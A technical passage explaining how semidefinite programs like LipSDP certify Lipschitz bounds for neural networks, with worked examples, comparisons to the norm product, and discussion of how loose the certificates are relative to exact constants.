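This ordinary substitution of new variables into a quadratic form is called the change of basis, though the name is loose because $R_k$ is usually not square. Every layer now has a constraint on the same vector $\Delta\mathbf{x}$, so we can add the constraints by adding their matrices.

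The property to be proved needs the same treatment. It concerns $\Delta x_0$ and $\Delta f = W_\ell\Delta x_\ell$, so its matrix $Q_f$ becomes $R_f^\top Q_f R_f$, where $R_f$ has the blocks $E_0$ and $W_\ell E_\ell$. Subtracting it from the sum of the layers gives

$$M = \sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} R_k^\top Q_k R_k \;-\; R_f^\top Q_f R_f ,$$

and the certificate is the requirement $M \preceq 0$, that is, that $M$ have no positive eigenvalue.

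This construction does not require the layers to form a simple chain. For example, if a skip connection adds the input to the pre-activation of the second hidden layer, so that $x_2 = \phi(W_1x_1 + x_0 + b_1)$, the upper block of $R_1$ becomes $W_1E_1 + E_0$ and the rest does not change.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $\mathcal{C}_0$ be the region of inputs under consideration, and let $\mathcal{D}_k$ be the set of pre-activation vectors that layer $k$ can receive from inputs in $\mathcal{C}_0$. For each layer, let $\mathcal{Q}_k$ be a set of matrices whose constraints hold for every pair of vectors in $\mathcal{D}_k$. Hashemi and colleagues prove that if $M \preceq 0$ for some choice of $Q_0\in\mathcal{Q}_0,\dots,Q_{\ell-1}\in\mathcal{Q}_{\ell-1}$, then the inequality with the matrix $Q_f$ holds for every pair of inputs in $\mathcal{C}_0$.

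To prove it, take any two inputs in $\mathcal{C}_0$, run the network on both and form $\Delta\mathbf{x}$. Since $M \preceq 0$, we have $\Delta\mathbf{x}^\top M\Delta\mathbf{x} \le 0$. Writing out $M$ and moving the last term to the other side gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} \begin{bmatrix} W_k\Delta x_k \\ \Delta x_{k+1} \end{bmatrix}^\top Q_k \begin{bmatrix} W_k\Delta x_k \\ \Delta x_{k+1} \end{bmatrix} \;\le\; \begin{bmatrix} \Delta x_0 \\ \Delta f \end{bmatrix}^\top Q_f \begin{bmatrix} \Delta x_0 \\ \Delta f \end{bmatrix} .$$

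Every term on the left is non-negative, because the input to layer $k$ lies in $\mathcal{D}_k$ in both runs and the constraint $Q_k$ holds there. The right side is therefore non-negative, as claimed.

This is the S-procedure with many known inequalities, and its weights are the entries of the multipliers inside the $Q_k$. The matrix $M$ is linear in the $Q_k$ and $Q_f$, so $M \preceq 0$ is a linear matrix inequality in the multipliers and any unknown entries of $Q_f$, such as $\rho$.

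The sets $\mathcal{Q}_k$ may differ from layer to layer, so a softmax layer, whose constraint has a single weight, can follow ReLU layers with one weight per neuron. A failed search proves nothing about the network, because the proof uses $M$ only on differences that two runs can produce, while $M \preceq 0$ is a condition on all vectors with $n_0+n$ entries, including many that no pair of inputs can produce.

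### LipSDP in block form

For the global Lipschitz bound, $\mathcal{C}_0$ is the whole input space and $Q_f = \mathrm{blkdiag}(\rho I, -I)$. Each layer contributes its slope constraint, with a diagonal, non-negative multiplier $T_k$. LipSDP minimises $\rho$ over $\rho$ and the multipliers, subject to $M \preceq 0$.

With one hidden layer and slopes in $[0,1]$, writing $T$ for $T_0$, the condition is

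$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_0^\top T \\ TW_0 & -2T + W_1^\top W_1 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

A general slope interval $[\alpha,\beta]$ multiplies the off-diagonal blocks by $\alpha+\beta$ and adds $-2\alpha\beta\,W_0^\top TW_0$ to the upper-left block.

Fazlyab and colleagues derived this condition in 2019, and Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, corrected it by restricting $T$ to diagonal matrices. Two hidden layers with slopes in $[0,1]$ give

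$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_0^\top T_0 & 0 \\ T_0W_0 & -2T_0 & W_1^\top T_1 \\ 0 & T_1W_1 & -2T_1 + W_2^\top W_2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The two zero blocks appear because no constraint involves both $\Delta x_0$ and $\Delta x_2$. In a deeper network, each layer's constraint still involves only $\Delta x_k$ and $\Delta x_{k+1}$, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal, with non-zero blocks only on the main diagonal and immediately next to it. A skip connection adds non-zero blocks elsewhere. In the example above, where the input also enters the second hidden layer, the two corner blocks become $T_1$ instead of zero.

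*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) scales the same condition differently. It puts the identity in the first diagonal block and the squared bound in the last, reverses all signs, and adds rows for the output. Its multipliers equal $T_k/\rho$, so they are not directly comparable with those above, but the smallest bound is the same. The added rows make the last weight matrix appear linearly, whereas the form above contains the product $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$.

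### One weight per neuron or one per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues define versions of the program that differ in how much they restrict the multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron gives every neuron its own weight, so each $T_k$ can be any non-negative diagonal matrix. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight for the whole layer, so $T_k = \lambda_kI$.

For the MNIST classifier of Hashemi and colleagues, which has 784 inputs and a total of 200 neurons in three hidden layers, the matrix $M$ has 984 rows in both LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. LipSDP-Neuron has 201 unknowns, one weight per neuron plus $\rho$, while LipSDP-Layer has 4, one weight per hidden layer plus $\rho$. Any solution of LipSDP-Layer is also a solution of LipSDP-Neuron, so LipSDP-Neuron's bound is never larger, though it takes longer to compute.

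How much the individual weights help can depend on how the neurons are scaled. A ReLU satisfies $\max(0,cz) = c\max(0,z)$ for $c>0$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, point out that this rescaling can make the norm product arbitrarily large. It can also change the LipSDP-Layer bound, but not the LipSDP-Neuron bound.

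This follows from the block matrix. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, so that $DW_0$ and $W_1D^{-1}$ replace $W_0$ and $W_1$. If $T$ and $\rho$ satisfy the original inequality, then $D^{-1}TD^{-1}$ and the same $\rho$ satisfy the new one, since the two block matrices differ only by a change of variables in the hidden layer. This new multiplier matrix is again diagonal and non-negative, so LipSDP-Neuron allows it. LipSDP-Layer allows only multiples of the identity, and $D^{-1}TD^{-1}$ is usually not one even when $T$ is.

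The network $(\max(0,10x_1),\ 10\max(0,x_2))$ from the discussion of multipliers is an example. Its bound is 100 from the norm product, 10 with separate weights, and 50.5 with a shared one. Moving the factor 10 of the second neuron from its outgoing to its incoming weight gives $W_0 = 10I$ and $W_1 = I$. This leaves the function unchanged, but all three bounds become 10.

### Why the bound never exceeds the norm product

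For one hidden layer and slopes in $[0,1]$, a particular choice of $T$ already gives the norm product. The proof uses the Schur complement, a way to remove one block of variables from a matrix inequality. Consider the matrix with blocks $X$, $Y$, $Y^\top$ and $Z$, where $Z$ is negative definite (all its eigenvalues are below zero). For a fixed vector $u$, the expression

$$u^\top Xu + 2u^\top Yw + w^\top Zw$$

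is largest at $w = -Z^{-1}Y^\top u$, where it equals $u^\top(X - YZ^{-1}Y^\top)u$. The full matrix has no positive eigenvalue exactly when this largest value is never positive, so

$$\begin{bmatrix} X & Y \\ Y^\top & Z \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad X - YZ^{-1}Y^\top \preceq 0 .$$

The smaller matrix on the right is the Schur complement of $Z$.

In LipSDP, $X = -\rho I$, $Y = W_0^\top T$ and $Z = -2T + W_1^\top W_1$. Choose $T = \lVert W_1\rVert^2 I$, assuming that $W_1$ is not zero. No eigenvalue of $W_1^\top W_1$ exceeds $\lVert W_1\rVert^2$, so $Z \preceq -\lVert W_1\rVert^2I$. Hence $Z$ is negative definite, and $-Z^{-1} \preceq \lVert W_1\rVert^{-2}I$. The Schur complement satisfies

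$$-\rho I + W_0^\top T(-Z^{-1})TW_0 \;\preceq\; -\rho I + \lVert W_1\rVert^2\,W_0^\top W_0 \;\preceq\; \big(\lVert W_1\rVert^2\lVert W_0\rVert^2 - \rho\big)I .$$

With $\rho = \lVert W_1\rVert^2\lVert W_0\rVert^2$ the right side is zero, so the inequality holds and certifies the bound $\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_0\rVert$. Minimising $\rho$ over all allowed $T$ can only match or improve this bound. Because the chosen $T$ is a multiple of the identity, the result also holds for LipSDP-Layer.

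The argument also shows that LipSDP always has a solution. An appendix to *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) argues for this with half the multiplier, $T = \tfrac12\lVert W_1\rVert^2I$. That choice makes $Z$ singular, so the Schur complement also requires that $TW_0$ have no component in the null space of $Z$. A single neuron with both weights equal to 1 violates this condition. Its matrix at $T = \tfrac12$ has rows $(-\rho,\ \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,\ 0)$, and therefore has a positive eigenvalue for every $\rho$. Using $T = \lVert W_1\rVert^2I$ avoids this problem.

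For deeper networks, Syed and Hu note that the norm product corresponds to one admissible choice of multipliers. In the scaling used here, it is

$$T_k = \tau_kI, \qquad \tau_k = \lVert W_{k+1}\rVert^2\cdots\lVert W_\ell\rVert^2 ,$$

so the weight on each layer is the square of the norm product of everything after it. To check the choice, start from the inequality $2p^\top q \le \lVert p\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2$, with $p = W_k\Delta x_k$ and $q = \Delta x_{k+1}$. It bounds the contribution of layer $k$ to $\Delta\mathbf{x}^\top M\Delta\mathbf{x}$:

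$$2\tau_k\big(p^\top q - \lVert q\rVert^2\big) \;\le\; \tau_k\big(\lVert W_k\rVert^2\lVert\Delta x_k\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta x_{k+1}\rVert^2\big) .$$

Since $\tau_k\lVert W_k\rVert^2 = \tau_{k-1}$, adding the layers cancels all the intermediate terms. The last one cancels against $\lVert W_\ell\Delta x_\ell\rVert^2$, which is at most $\lVert W_\ell\rVert^2\lVert\Delta x_\ell\rVert^2$. The remaining coefficient of $\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2$ is the squared norm product minus $\rho$, which is zero when the two are equal.

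The same proof shows where the norm product loses information. Replacing $2p^\top q$ with $\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2$ discards $\lVert p-q\rVert^2$ and leaves only $\lVert q\rVert \le \lVert p\rVert$. This inequality also holds for an activation function that reverses the sign of its input.

Applying the Schur complement repeatedly gives another view of what LipSDP gains. For slopes in $[0,1]$, removing the blocks of the tridiagonal matrix one at a time, from the input onwards, produces the matrices

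$$S_1 = 2T_0 - \tfrac1\rho\,T_0W_0W_0^\top T_0, \qquad S_{k+1} = 2T_k - T_kW_kS_k^{-1}W_k^\top T_k .$$

If they are all positive definite and $S_\ell - W_\ell^\top W_\ell \succeq 0$, then for any two inputs

$$\rho\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \Delta x_1^\top S_1\Delta x_1 \;\ge\; \cdots \;\ge\; \Delta x_\ell^\top S_\ell\,\Delta x_\ell \;\ge\; \lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 .$$

Kuang and colleagues describe this chain in the other scaling. Each $S_k$ defines a weighted distance between the activations of the two runs, and this distance never grows from one layer to the next. The norm product uses only one number per layer, the greatest stretch in any direction. $S_k$ can weight directions differently, so a direction that one layer stretches strongly need not be treated as the one that the next layer stretches most.

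### The absolute value by hand

The network $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) = |x|$ has $W_0 = (1,-1)^\top$ and $W_1 = (1,1)$. Both have norm $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is 2, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1. With $T = tI$, the LipSDP inequality is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho & t & -t \\ t & 1-2t & 1 \\ -t & 1 & 1-2t \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

Let $a$ be the change in the input and $b_1$, $b_2$ the changes in the two neurons' outputs. The quadratic form of this matrix simplifies if one uses the sum $s = b_1+b_2$, which is the change in the network's output, and the difference $d = b_1-b_2$:

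$$-\rho a^2 + 2t\,ad - t\,d^2 + (1-t)\,s^2 .$$

The variable $s$ appears only in the last term, so the form can be non-positive everywhere only if $t \ge 1$. The other terms form a quadratic in $a$ and $d$, which is non-positive everywhere exactly when $\rho t \ge t^2$, or $\rho \ge t$. The smallest possible $\rho$ is therefore 1, attained at $t = 1$. The certified bound is 1, which is exact, so no other multiplier could improve on it.

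The multiplier from the norm-product proof, $t = \lVert W_1\rVert^2 = 2$, gives $\rho = 2$ and a bound of about 1.41. The optimal multiplier, $t = 1$, makes the lower-right block singular in the direction $(1,1)$, which is harmless because $W_0$ is orthogonal to that direction.

Written out, the certificate is the identity

$$a^2 - (b_1+b_2)^2 = 2b_1(a-b_1) + 2b_2(-a-b_2) + (a-b_1+b_2)^2 .$$

The first two terms on the right are twice the neurons' slope constraints. The second neuron's pre-activation is $-x$, so it changes by $-a$. The slope constraints make the first two terms non-negative, and the last term is a square, so the left side is non-negative and the output changes by at most $|a|$. If the inputs are 3 and $-1$, for example, then $a = 4$, $b_1 = 3$ and $b_2 = -1$. The left side is $16-4 = 12$, and the terms on the right are 6, 6 and 0.

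Adding another ReLU after the sum does not change the function, because $|x|$ is never negative, but it produces a network with two hidden layers. The third weight matrix is $W_2 = 1$, and the norm product is still 2. Setting all multipliers and $\rho$ to 1 in the two-layer inequality gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & -2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

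If $c$ is the change in the last neuron's output, the quadratic form of this matrix is $-(a-b_1+b_2)^2 - (b_1+b_2-c)^2$. It is never positive, so the certified bound is again 1.

### How the program uses opposite signs

The bound for $|x|$ is exact because the two neurons' outputs never change in the same direction. The norm product does not reflect this, because reversing the sign of a neuron's incoming weights leaves $\lVert W_0\rVert$ unchanged. With $W_0 = (1,1)^\top$ instead of $(1,-1)^\top$, the network computes $2\max(0,x)$, for which the norm product of 2 is exact. The sign enters LipSDP through the off-diagonal block $W_0^\top T$, and the LipSDP bound is 1 for $|x|$ and 2 for $2\max(0,x)$.

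For a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron has a closed form. Let neuron $i$ have incoming weight $u_i$ and outgoing weight $v_i$, both non-zero, and let $c_i = u_iv_i$. As the neuron's slope varies from 0 to 1, its contribution to the network's slope varies from 0 to $c_i$. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive $c_i$ and $N$ the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The norm product is at least $P+N$ whatever the signs of the $c_i$, while LipSDP-Neuron takes the signs into account and gives $m = \max(P,N)$.

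To prove this, give neuron $i$ the weight $m\,|v_i/u_i|$. Let $a$ be the change in the input, and let $r_i$ be the change in the neuron's output divided by $u_i$. The neuron's slope constraint then contributes $2m|c_i|\,r_i(a-r_i)$. Write $p$ for the sum of $c_ir_i$ over the neurons with positive $c_i$, and $q$ for the sum of $|c_i|r_i$ over the others, so that the output changes by $p-q$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $m\sum|c_i|r_i^2 \ge p^2+q^2$, and therefore

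$$m^2a^2 - (p-q)^2 - \sum_i 2m|c_i|\,r_i(a-r_i) \;\ge\; m^2a^2 - 2ma(p+q) + (p+q)^2 = (ma-p-q)^2 \ge 0 .$$

This certifies $\rho = m^2$. No smaller value is possible, because the slope constraints allow all neurons with positive $c_i$ to have slope 1 while the others have slope 0, or the reverse.

For $|x|$, the products are $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = -1$, so $P = N = 1$ and the bound is 1. Kuang and colleagues use the example $\varphi(\mu x)-\varphi(\lambda x)$ with $\mu>\lambda>0$. The bound is $\mu$ if the slopes of $\varphi$ lie in $[0,1]$, and $\mu+\lambda$ if they lie in $[-1,1]$. If all the products have the same sign, as in the network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x) = x$, no terms cancel and the bound is $P+N$, even though the true constant may be smaller.

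LipSDP-Neuron thus improves on the norm product in two ways, by weighting the neurons separately and by using the fact that slopes are never negative. Setting the slope interval to $[-1,1]$ isolates the effect of the weights. Then $\alpha+\beta = 0$, so the off-diagonal blocks vanish, and for one hidden layer the inequality splits into

$$2W_0^\top TW_0 \preceq \rho I \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_1^\top W_1 \preceq 2T .$$

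With $2T = D^2$, these conditions become $\lVert DW_0\rVert \le \sqrt\rho$ and $\lVert W_1D^{-1}\rVert \le 1$. The best certified bound is therefore the smallest product of these two norms over all rescalings of the neurons. The same argument works layer by layer in deeper networks.

An experiment by Kuang and colleagues indicates the size of the two effects. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST. Its norm product was 26.78, and the best rescaling they found reduced this to 21.94. ECLipsE, which solves the LipSDP inequality approximately, one layer at a time, gave 17.88. Rescaling alone accounts for 4.84 of the total reduction of 8.90, or 54%, and the rest depends on the slopes being non-negative. The full LipSDP-Neuron program can only match or lower 17.88, so rescaling's share may be smaller than 54%. Kuang and colleagues also report that the difference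 between the rescaled norm product and the semidefinite bounds nearly disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

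## Measure how loose the certificate is

Comparing LipSDP with the norm product shows which bound is smaller, but not how far either is above the true Lipschitz constant. That gap has several causes, and very small networks can show them one at a time.

### A bound of 2 for the identity

The network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x) = x$ has Lipschitz constant 1. Let $a$ be the change in its input and $b_1$, $b_2$ the changes in the two neurons' outputs. The network's output then changes by $d = b_1-b_2$. With $s = b_1+b_2$ and $T = tI$, the quadratic form in the LipSDP inequality is

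$$-\rho a^2 + 2t\,ad - (t-1)\,d^2 - t\,s^2 .$$

It is non-positive everywhere exactly when $t > 1$ and $\rho(t-1) \ge t^2$. For a given $t$, the smallest allowed $\rho$ is $t^2/(t-1)$. This has its minimum of 4 at $t = 2$, so the certified bound is 2, the same as the norm product. Separate weights for the two neurons do not help, because the changes $b_1 = a$ and $b_2 = -a$ satisfy both slope constraints and change the output by $2a$, so no choice of multiplier gives a bound below 2.

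Those changes never occur together in this network. If both neurons have a bias of 1, the changes do occur together, and the true constant rises to 2. The same certificate is therefore exact for the network with biases but twice the true constant for the network without them.

Similarly, for every ReLU network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, some choice of biases attains the LipSDP-Neuron bound $\max(P,N)$, derived earlier from the positive and negative weight products. If each neuron with a positive product has bias 1 and every other neuron has bias $-1$, only the neurons with positive products are active near $x = 0$, so the network has slope $P$ there. Exchanging the biases gives slope $-N$.

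For other biases, the true constant can be far below the certified bound. Kuang and colleagues prove that changing only the biases of a network with $d$ hidden neurons can move its constant from zero to a value proportional to $d$. For example, suppose all incoming weights are 1, half the outgoing weights are 1, and the other half are $-1$. If all biases are equal, the neurons cancel and the output is constant. If the biases are 1 for the neurons in one half and $-1$ for those in the other, the slope near zero is $d/2$ in absolute value. LipSDP returns $d/2$ in both cases. The exact constant is easy to find here by comparing slopes, since the function has at most $d+1$ linear pieces.

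### Activation patterns that cannot occur

To treat larger networks, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, define a "formal" Lipschitz constant. For slopes in $[0,1]$ it is

$$L_{\text{formal}} = \max_{D_1,\dots,D_\ell} \lVert W_\ell D_\ell W_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1W_0\rVert ,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. These entries are the slopes of the neurons in hidden layer $k$. The maximum runs over all combinations of slopes, including those that no input produces. A slope constraint on a neuron requires only that its output change be some number in $[0,1]$ times its pre-activation change. $L_{\text{formal}}$ is therefore the best bound that anyone could deduce from these constraints, and

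$$L \;\le\; L_{\text{formal}} \;\le\; \text{LipSDP bound}.$$

The gap between $L$ and $L_{\text{formal}}$ comes from activation patterns that cannot occur, and the gap between $L_{\text{formal}}$ and the LipSDP bound comes from the S-procedure. For the identity network, $L$, $L_{\text{formal}}$ and the LipSDP bound are 1, 2 and 2. For $|x|$, all three are 1.

In a ReLU network of any depth, $L_{\text{formal}}$ equals the largest true constant over all choices of biases. The norm is convex in each $D_k$ when the others are fixed, so some choice of slopes that are all 0 or 1 attains the maximum. For any input $x_0$, we can then choose the biases layer by layer so that each neuron's pre-activation at $x_0$ is 1 if its slope should be 1 and $-1$ if its slope should be 0. The network's Jacobian near $x_0$ is then the maximising matrix. A certificate that ignores biases must also hold for this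 network, so its bound cannot be below $L_{\text{formal}}$, whatever valid constraints it uses.

Depth creates impossible patterns even without biases. Kuang and colleagues give the example $y = \max(0,1000x)$ followed by $z = \max(0,-1000y)$. Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always zero and the true constant is 0. The slope constraints allow both neurons to have slope 1, so $L_{\text{formal}}$ is $10^6$. The norm product is also $10^6$, so the LipSDP bound, which lies between them, is $10^6$ too. With a bias of 1 on the second neuron, $z$ falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ rises from 0 to one millionth, so the bound becomes exact.

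### What the S-procedure loses

With one input, one output and one hidden layer, the LipSDP-Neuron bound equals $L_{\text{formal}}$. Two inputs are enough to break this equality. Take three unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees,

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \quad w_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),$$

and the network $f(x) = \sum_i \max(0,w_i^\top x)$. Its gradient is the sum of the vectors $w_i$ that belong to active neurons. The three vectors add up to zero, and any one or two of them add up to a vector of length 1, so $L = L_{\text{formal}} = 1$. LipSDP-Neuron nevertheless returns $\sqrt{9/8}$, about 1.061.

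To see why no multiplier does better, consider two fictitious sets of changes.

| | $\Delta x$ | Pre-activation changes | Neuron output changes | $\Delta f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,\,0)$ | $(1,\,-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac12)$ | $(1,\,\tfrac14,\,\tfrac14)$ | $\tfrac32$ |
| B | $(0,\,1)$ | $(0,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(0,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4})$ | $0$ |

Write $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta w_i$ for the changes in neuron $i$'s pre-activation and output. The slope constraint requires $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i) \ge 0$. In A this product is $-3/16$ for neurons 2 and 3, so A is impossible. In B it is $+3/16$ for the same two neurons, and for neuron 1 it is zero in both rows. The S-procedure requires

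$$\rho\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 - \Delta f^2 - \sum_i 2\lambda_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i) \ge 0$$

for all vectors, including A and B. Adding the requirements for A and B cancels every term with a weight $\lambda_i$ and leaves $2\rho - 9/4 \ge 0$. Hence $\rho \ge 9/8$ for any weights. The slack in B offsets the violation in A because the same weights have to serve for both.

The multiplier $T = \tfrac32 I$ attains this value. With $e_i = \Delta w_i-\tfrac12\Delta v_i$, the left side becomes $3\sum_i e_i^2 - (\sum_i e_i)^2$, which is non-negative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

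For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is limited. Let $A$ be the matrix whose $i$-th column is neuron $i$'s incoming weight vector multiplied by its outgoing weight. Then $L_{\text{formal}}$ is the largest value of $\lVert As\rVert$ over vectors $s$ of zeros and ones. Substituting $s_i = (1+t_i)/2$ turns this into maximising a quadratic form $z^\top\hat Mz$ over vectors $z$ with entries $\pm1$. A standard relaxation replaces $zz^\top$ with any positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1.

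Wang and colleagues show that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of this relaxation, so the two programs have the same optimal value. A 1998 theorem by Nesterov then implies that the bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.253, times $L_{\text{formal}}$.

If we measure an input change by its largest entry (the maximum norm) instead of its Euclidean length, the corresponding program has a similar guarantee, with Grothendieck's constant as the factor. The constant's exact value is unknown, but it is below 1.783. Wang and colleagues do not prove such a factor for deeper networks.

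They also measured the gap on ReLU networks trained on MNIST, for one output and the maximum norm. With 16 hidden neurons, they could try every activation pattern and found a formal constant of 175.24. Their program returned 185.18, 5.7% more. The largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs was also 175.24, so impossible activation patterns did not noticeably contribute to this gap.

For 256 hidden neurons, the program gave a bound of 425.04, and the largest sampled gradient was 306.98. There were too many patterns to try them all, so nobody knows how much of this difference comes from the S-procedure, from impossible patterns, or from a steeper point that the sample missed. The deepest network, with eight layers and 64 neurons in each hidden layer, had a bound of 8,327 and a largest sampled gradient of 1,131, so the bound was up to 7.4 times too large. The norm product was even looser,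 at about 82 million.

### What the 2019 evidence of tightness shows

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constants of networks trained on MNIST. For networks with five hidden layers, they compared LipSDP with the naive lower bound, $\lVert W_\ell\cdots W_0\rVert$, and concluded that the true constants are close to the lower bound.

Setting every slope to 1 is one of the combinations in the definition of $L_{\text{formal}}$, and therefore

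$$\lVert W_\ell\cdots W_0\rVert \;\le\; L_{\text{formal}} \;\le\; \text{LipSDP bound}.$$

The norm of the matrix product is thus a lower bound on the program's answer, but not necessarily on the network's constant. $L_{\text{formal}}$ lies between this norm and the LipSDP bound, so if the norm and the bound are close, the S-procedure has lost little. However, their closeness doesn't show how much looseness comes from impossible patterns. In the two-neuron example of Kuang and colleagues, the norm and the LipSDP bound are both $10^6$, but the true constant is zero.

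The norm is a lower bound on $L$ itself if some input gives every neuron slope 1. For a hyperbolic tangent network without biases, $x = 0$ is such an input, because every pre-activation is then zero and the hyperbolic tangent has slope 1 at zero.

### Lower bounds from search

For any two distinct inputs $x$ and $y$, the ratio $\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert/\lVert x-y\rVert$ is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of $f$. So is the norm of the derivative at any point where $f$ is differentiable. If a search finds a pair with ratio 8 and the certified bound is 10, the bound is at most 25% too large. The search can start from many random pairs and repeatedly move the inputs in the direction that increases the ratio.

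Automatic differentiation can return the wrong derivative where a ReLU's pre-activation is exactly zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give the example $2x - \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, so it returns 2 at $x = 0$. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this error cannot occur in networks that satisfy a condition called general position, and that almost all choices of weights and biases satisfy it. Evaluating the ratio for two actual inputs near the point avoids the problem.

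Random sampling alone can miss the steepest places. In experiments by Jordan and Dimakis, the largest gradient in a random sample was 42% below the exact Lipschitz constant for networks that tell handwritten ones from sevens, and 33% below it for networks trained on synthetic data. Dividing a certified bound by a value that is 42% too small makes the bound look 1.7 times looser than it is. They also tested CLEVER, which uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from sampled gradients. Its estimates were 37% too low for the digit networks and 28% too high for the synthetic ones, so they can't serve as either upper or lower bounds.

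### Exact constants of small networks

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the matrices for those pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so exact methods are designed to avoid checking every piece.

The method of Jordan and Dimakis, LipMIP, writes the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. Each neuron gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and linear inequalities tie $a$ to the sign of the pre-activation. Computing the gradient involves products $h = g\,a$, where $g$ is a partial result. If $g$ lies between known limits $l$ and $u$, four linear inequalities describe such a product exactly:

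$$l\,a \le h \le u\,a, \qquad g-u(1-a) \;\le\; h \;\le\; g-l(1-a).$$

The solver then maximises the norm of the gradient. Obtaining the limits $l$ and $u$ requires the inputs to lie in a bounded region. The basic method measures input changes by the maximum norm or the sum of absolute values. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

Jordan and Dimakis ran LipMIP on digit networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. It took 69 seconds on average, with large variation, and LipSDP's bound was 114% above the exact value. On networks with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, LipMIP took 39 seconds and LipSDP's bound was 39% above the exact value. These percentages do not isolate the S-procedure's loss, because LipSDP covers all inputs whereas LipMIP covered only a region, and because Jordan and Dimakis had to convert a Euclidean bound to another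 norm.

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) provides a comparison in the Euclidean norm over all inputs. Its method repeatedly splits the input space according to the state of one neuron and computes an upper bound for each part. It discards any part whose upper bound is below a value already found elsewhere. When the network is linear on a part, one matrix norm gives the exact value there. The method also handles other piecewise linear activations, including MaxMin, which sorts pairs of entries and has a LipSDP variant. The table uses small public datasets on wine quality and abalone age.

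| Data and layer sizes | Activation | Exact constant | LipSDP bound | Ratio | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 11–12–12–1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 1.84 | 1.06 | 37 s |
| Wine, 11–12–12–1 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2.87 | 1.03 | 2 s |
| Wine, 11–24–24–1 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 4.70 | 1.11 | 377 s |
| Abalone, 9–16–16–1 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 8.83 | 1.97 | 358 s |

Three of the four bounds are within about 11% of the exact constant, but the fourth is almost twice the exact constant. The abalone network is smaller than the larger wine network, so size alone does not predict the gap.

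The table contains only one ReLU network because, for most of the others, Splittgerber used the version of LipSDP with off-diagonal multipliers, which is invalid. Calculating the exact constant can also expose such faulty certificates. For a network trained on bicycle rental data, with 13 inputs, hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8 neurons and 3 outputs, the invalid version returned an upper bound of 5,895, little more than half the exact constant of 10,802.

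This one took almost 11 hours. For a ReLU network with layer sizes 11–24–24–1, the calculation had not finished after 12 hours.

Splittgerber's experiments also show that sampling can be unreliable. Evaluating the derivative at five million grid points gave 1.677 for the ReLU network in the table, close to the exact constant of 1.74. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, the same number of points gave 1.629, but the exact constant is 4.23.

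### Why no fast method is always exact

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it for every network unless P = NP. Their result does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that can approximate it as closely as desired for every network.

Li, Liu and You (2026) also rule this out in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*. Their main theorem concerns the solutions of certain optimisation problems as functions of a parameter, but the function in the proof is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. They start from a graph and give the network one input for each edge and one hidden neuron for each vertex. An activation pattern then divides the vertices into two groups, depending on whether their neurons are active. They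 choose the weights so that the square of the Lipschitz constant is almost exactly proportional to the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups.

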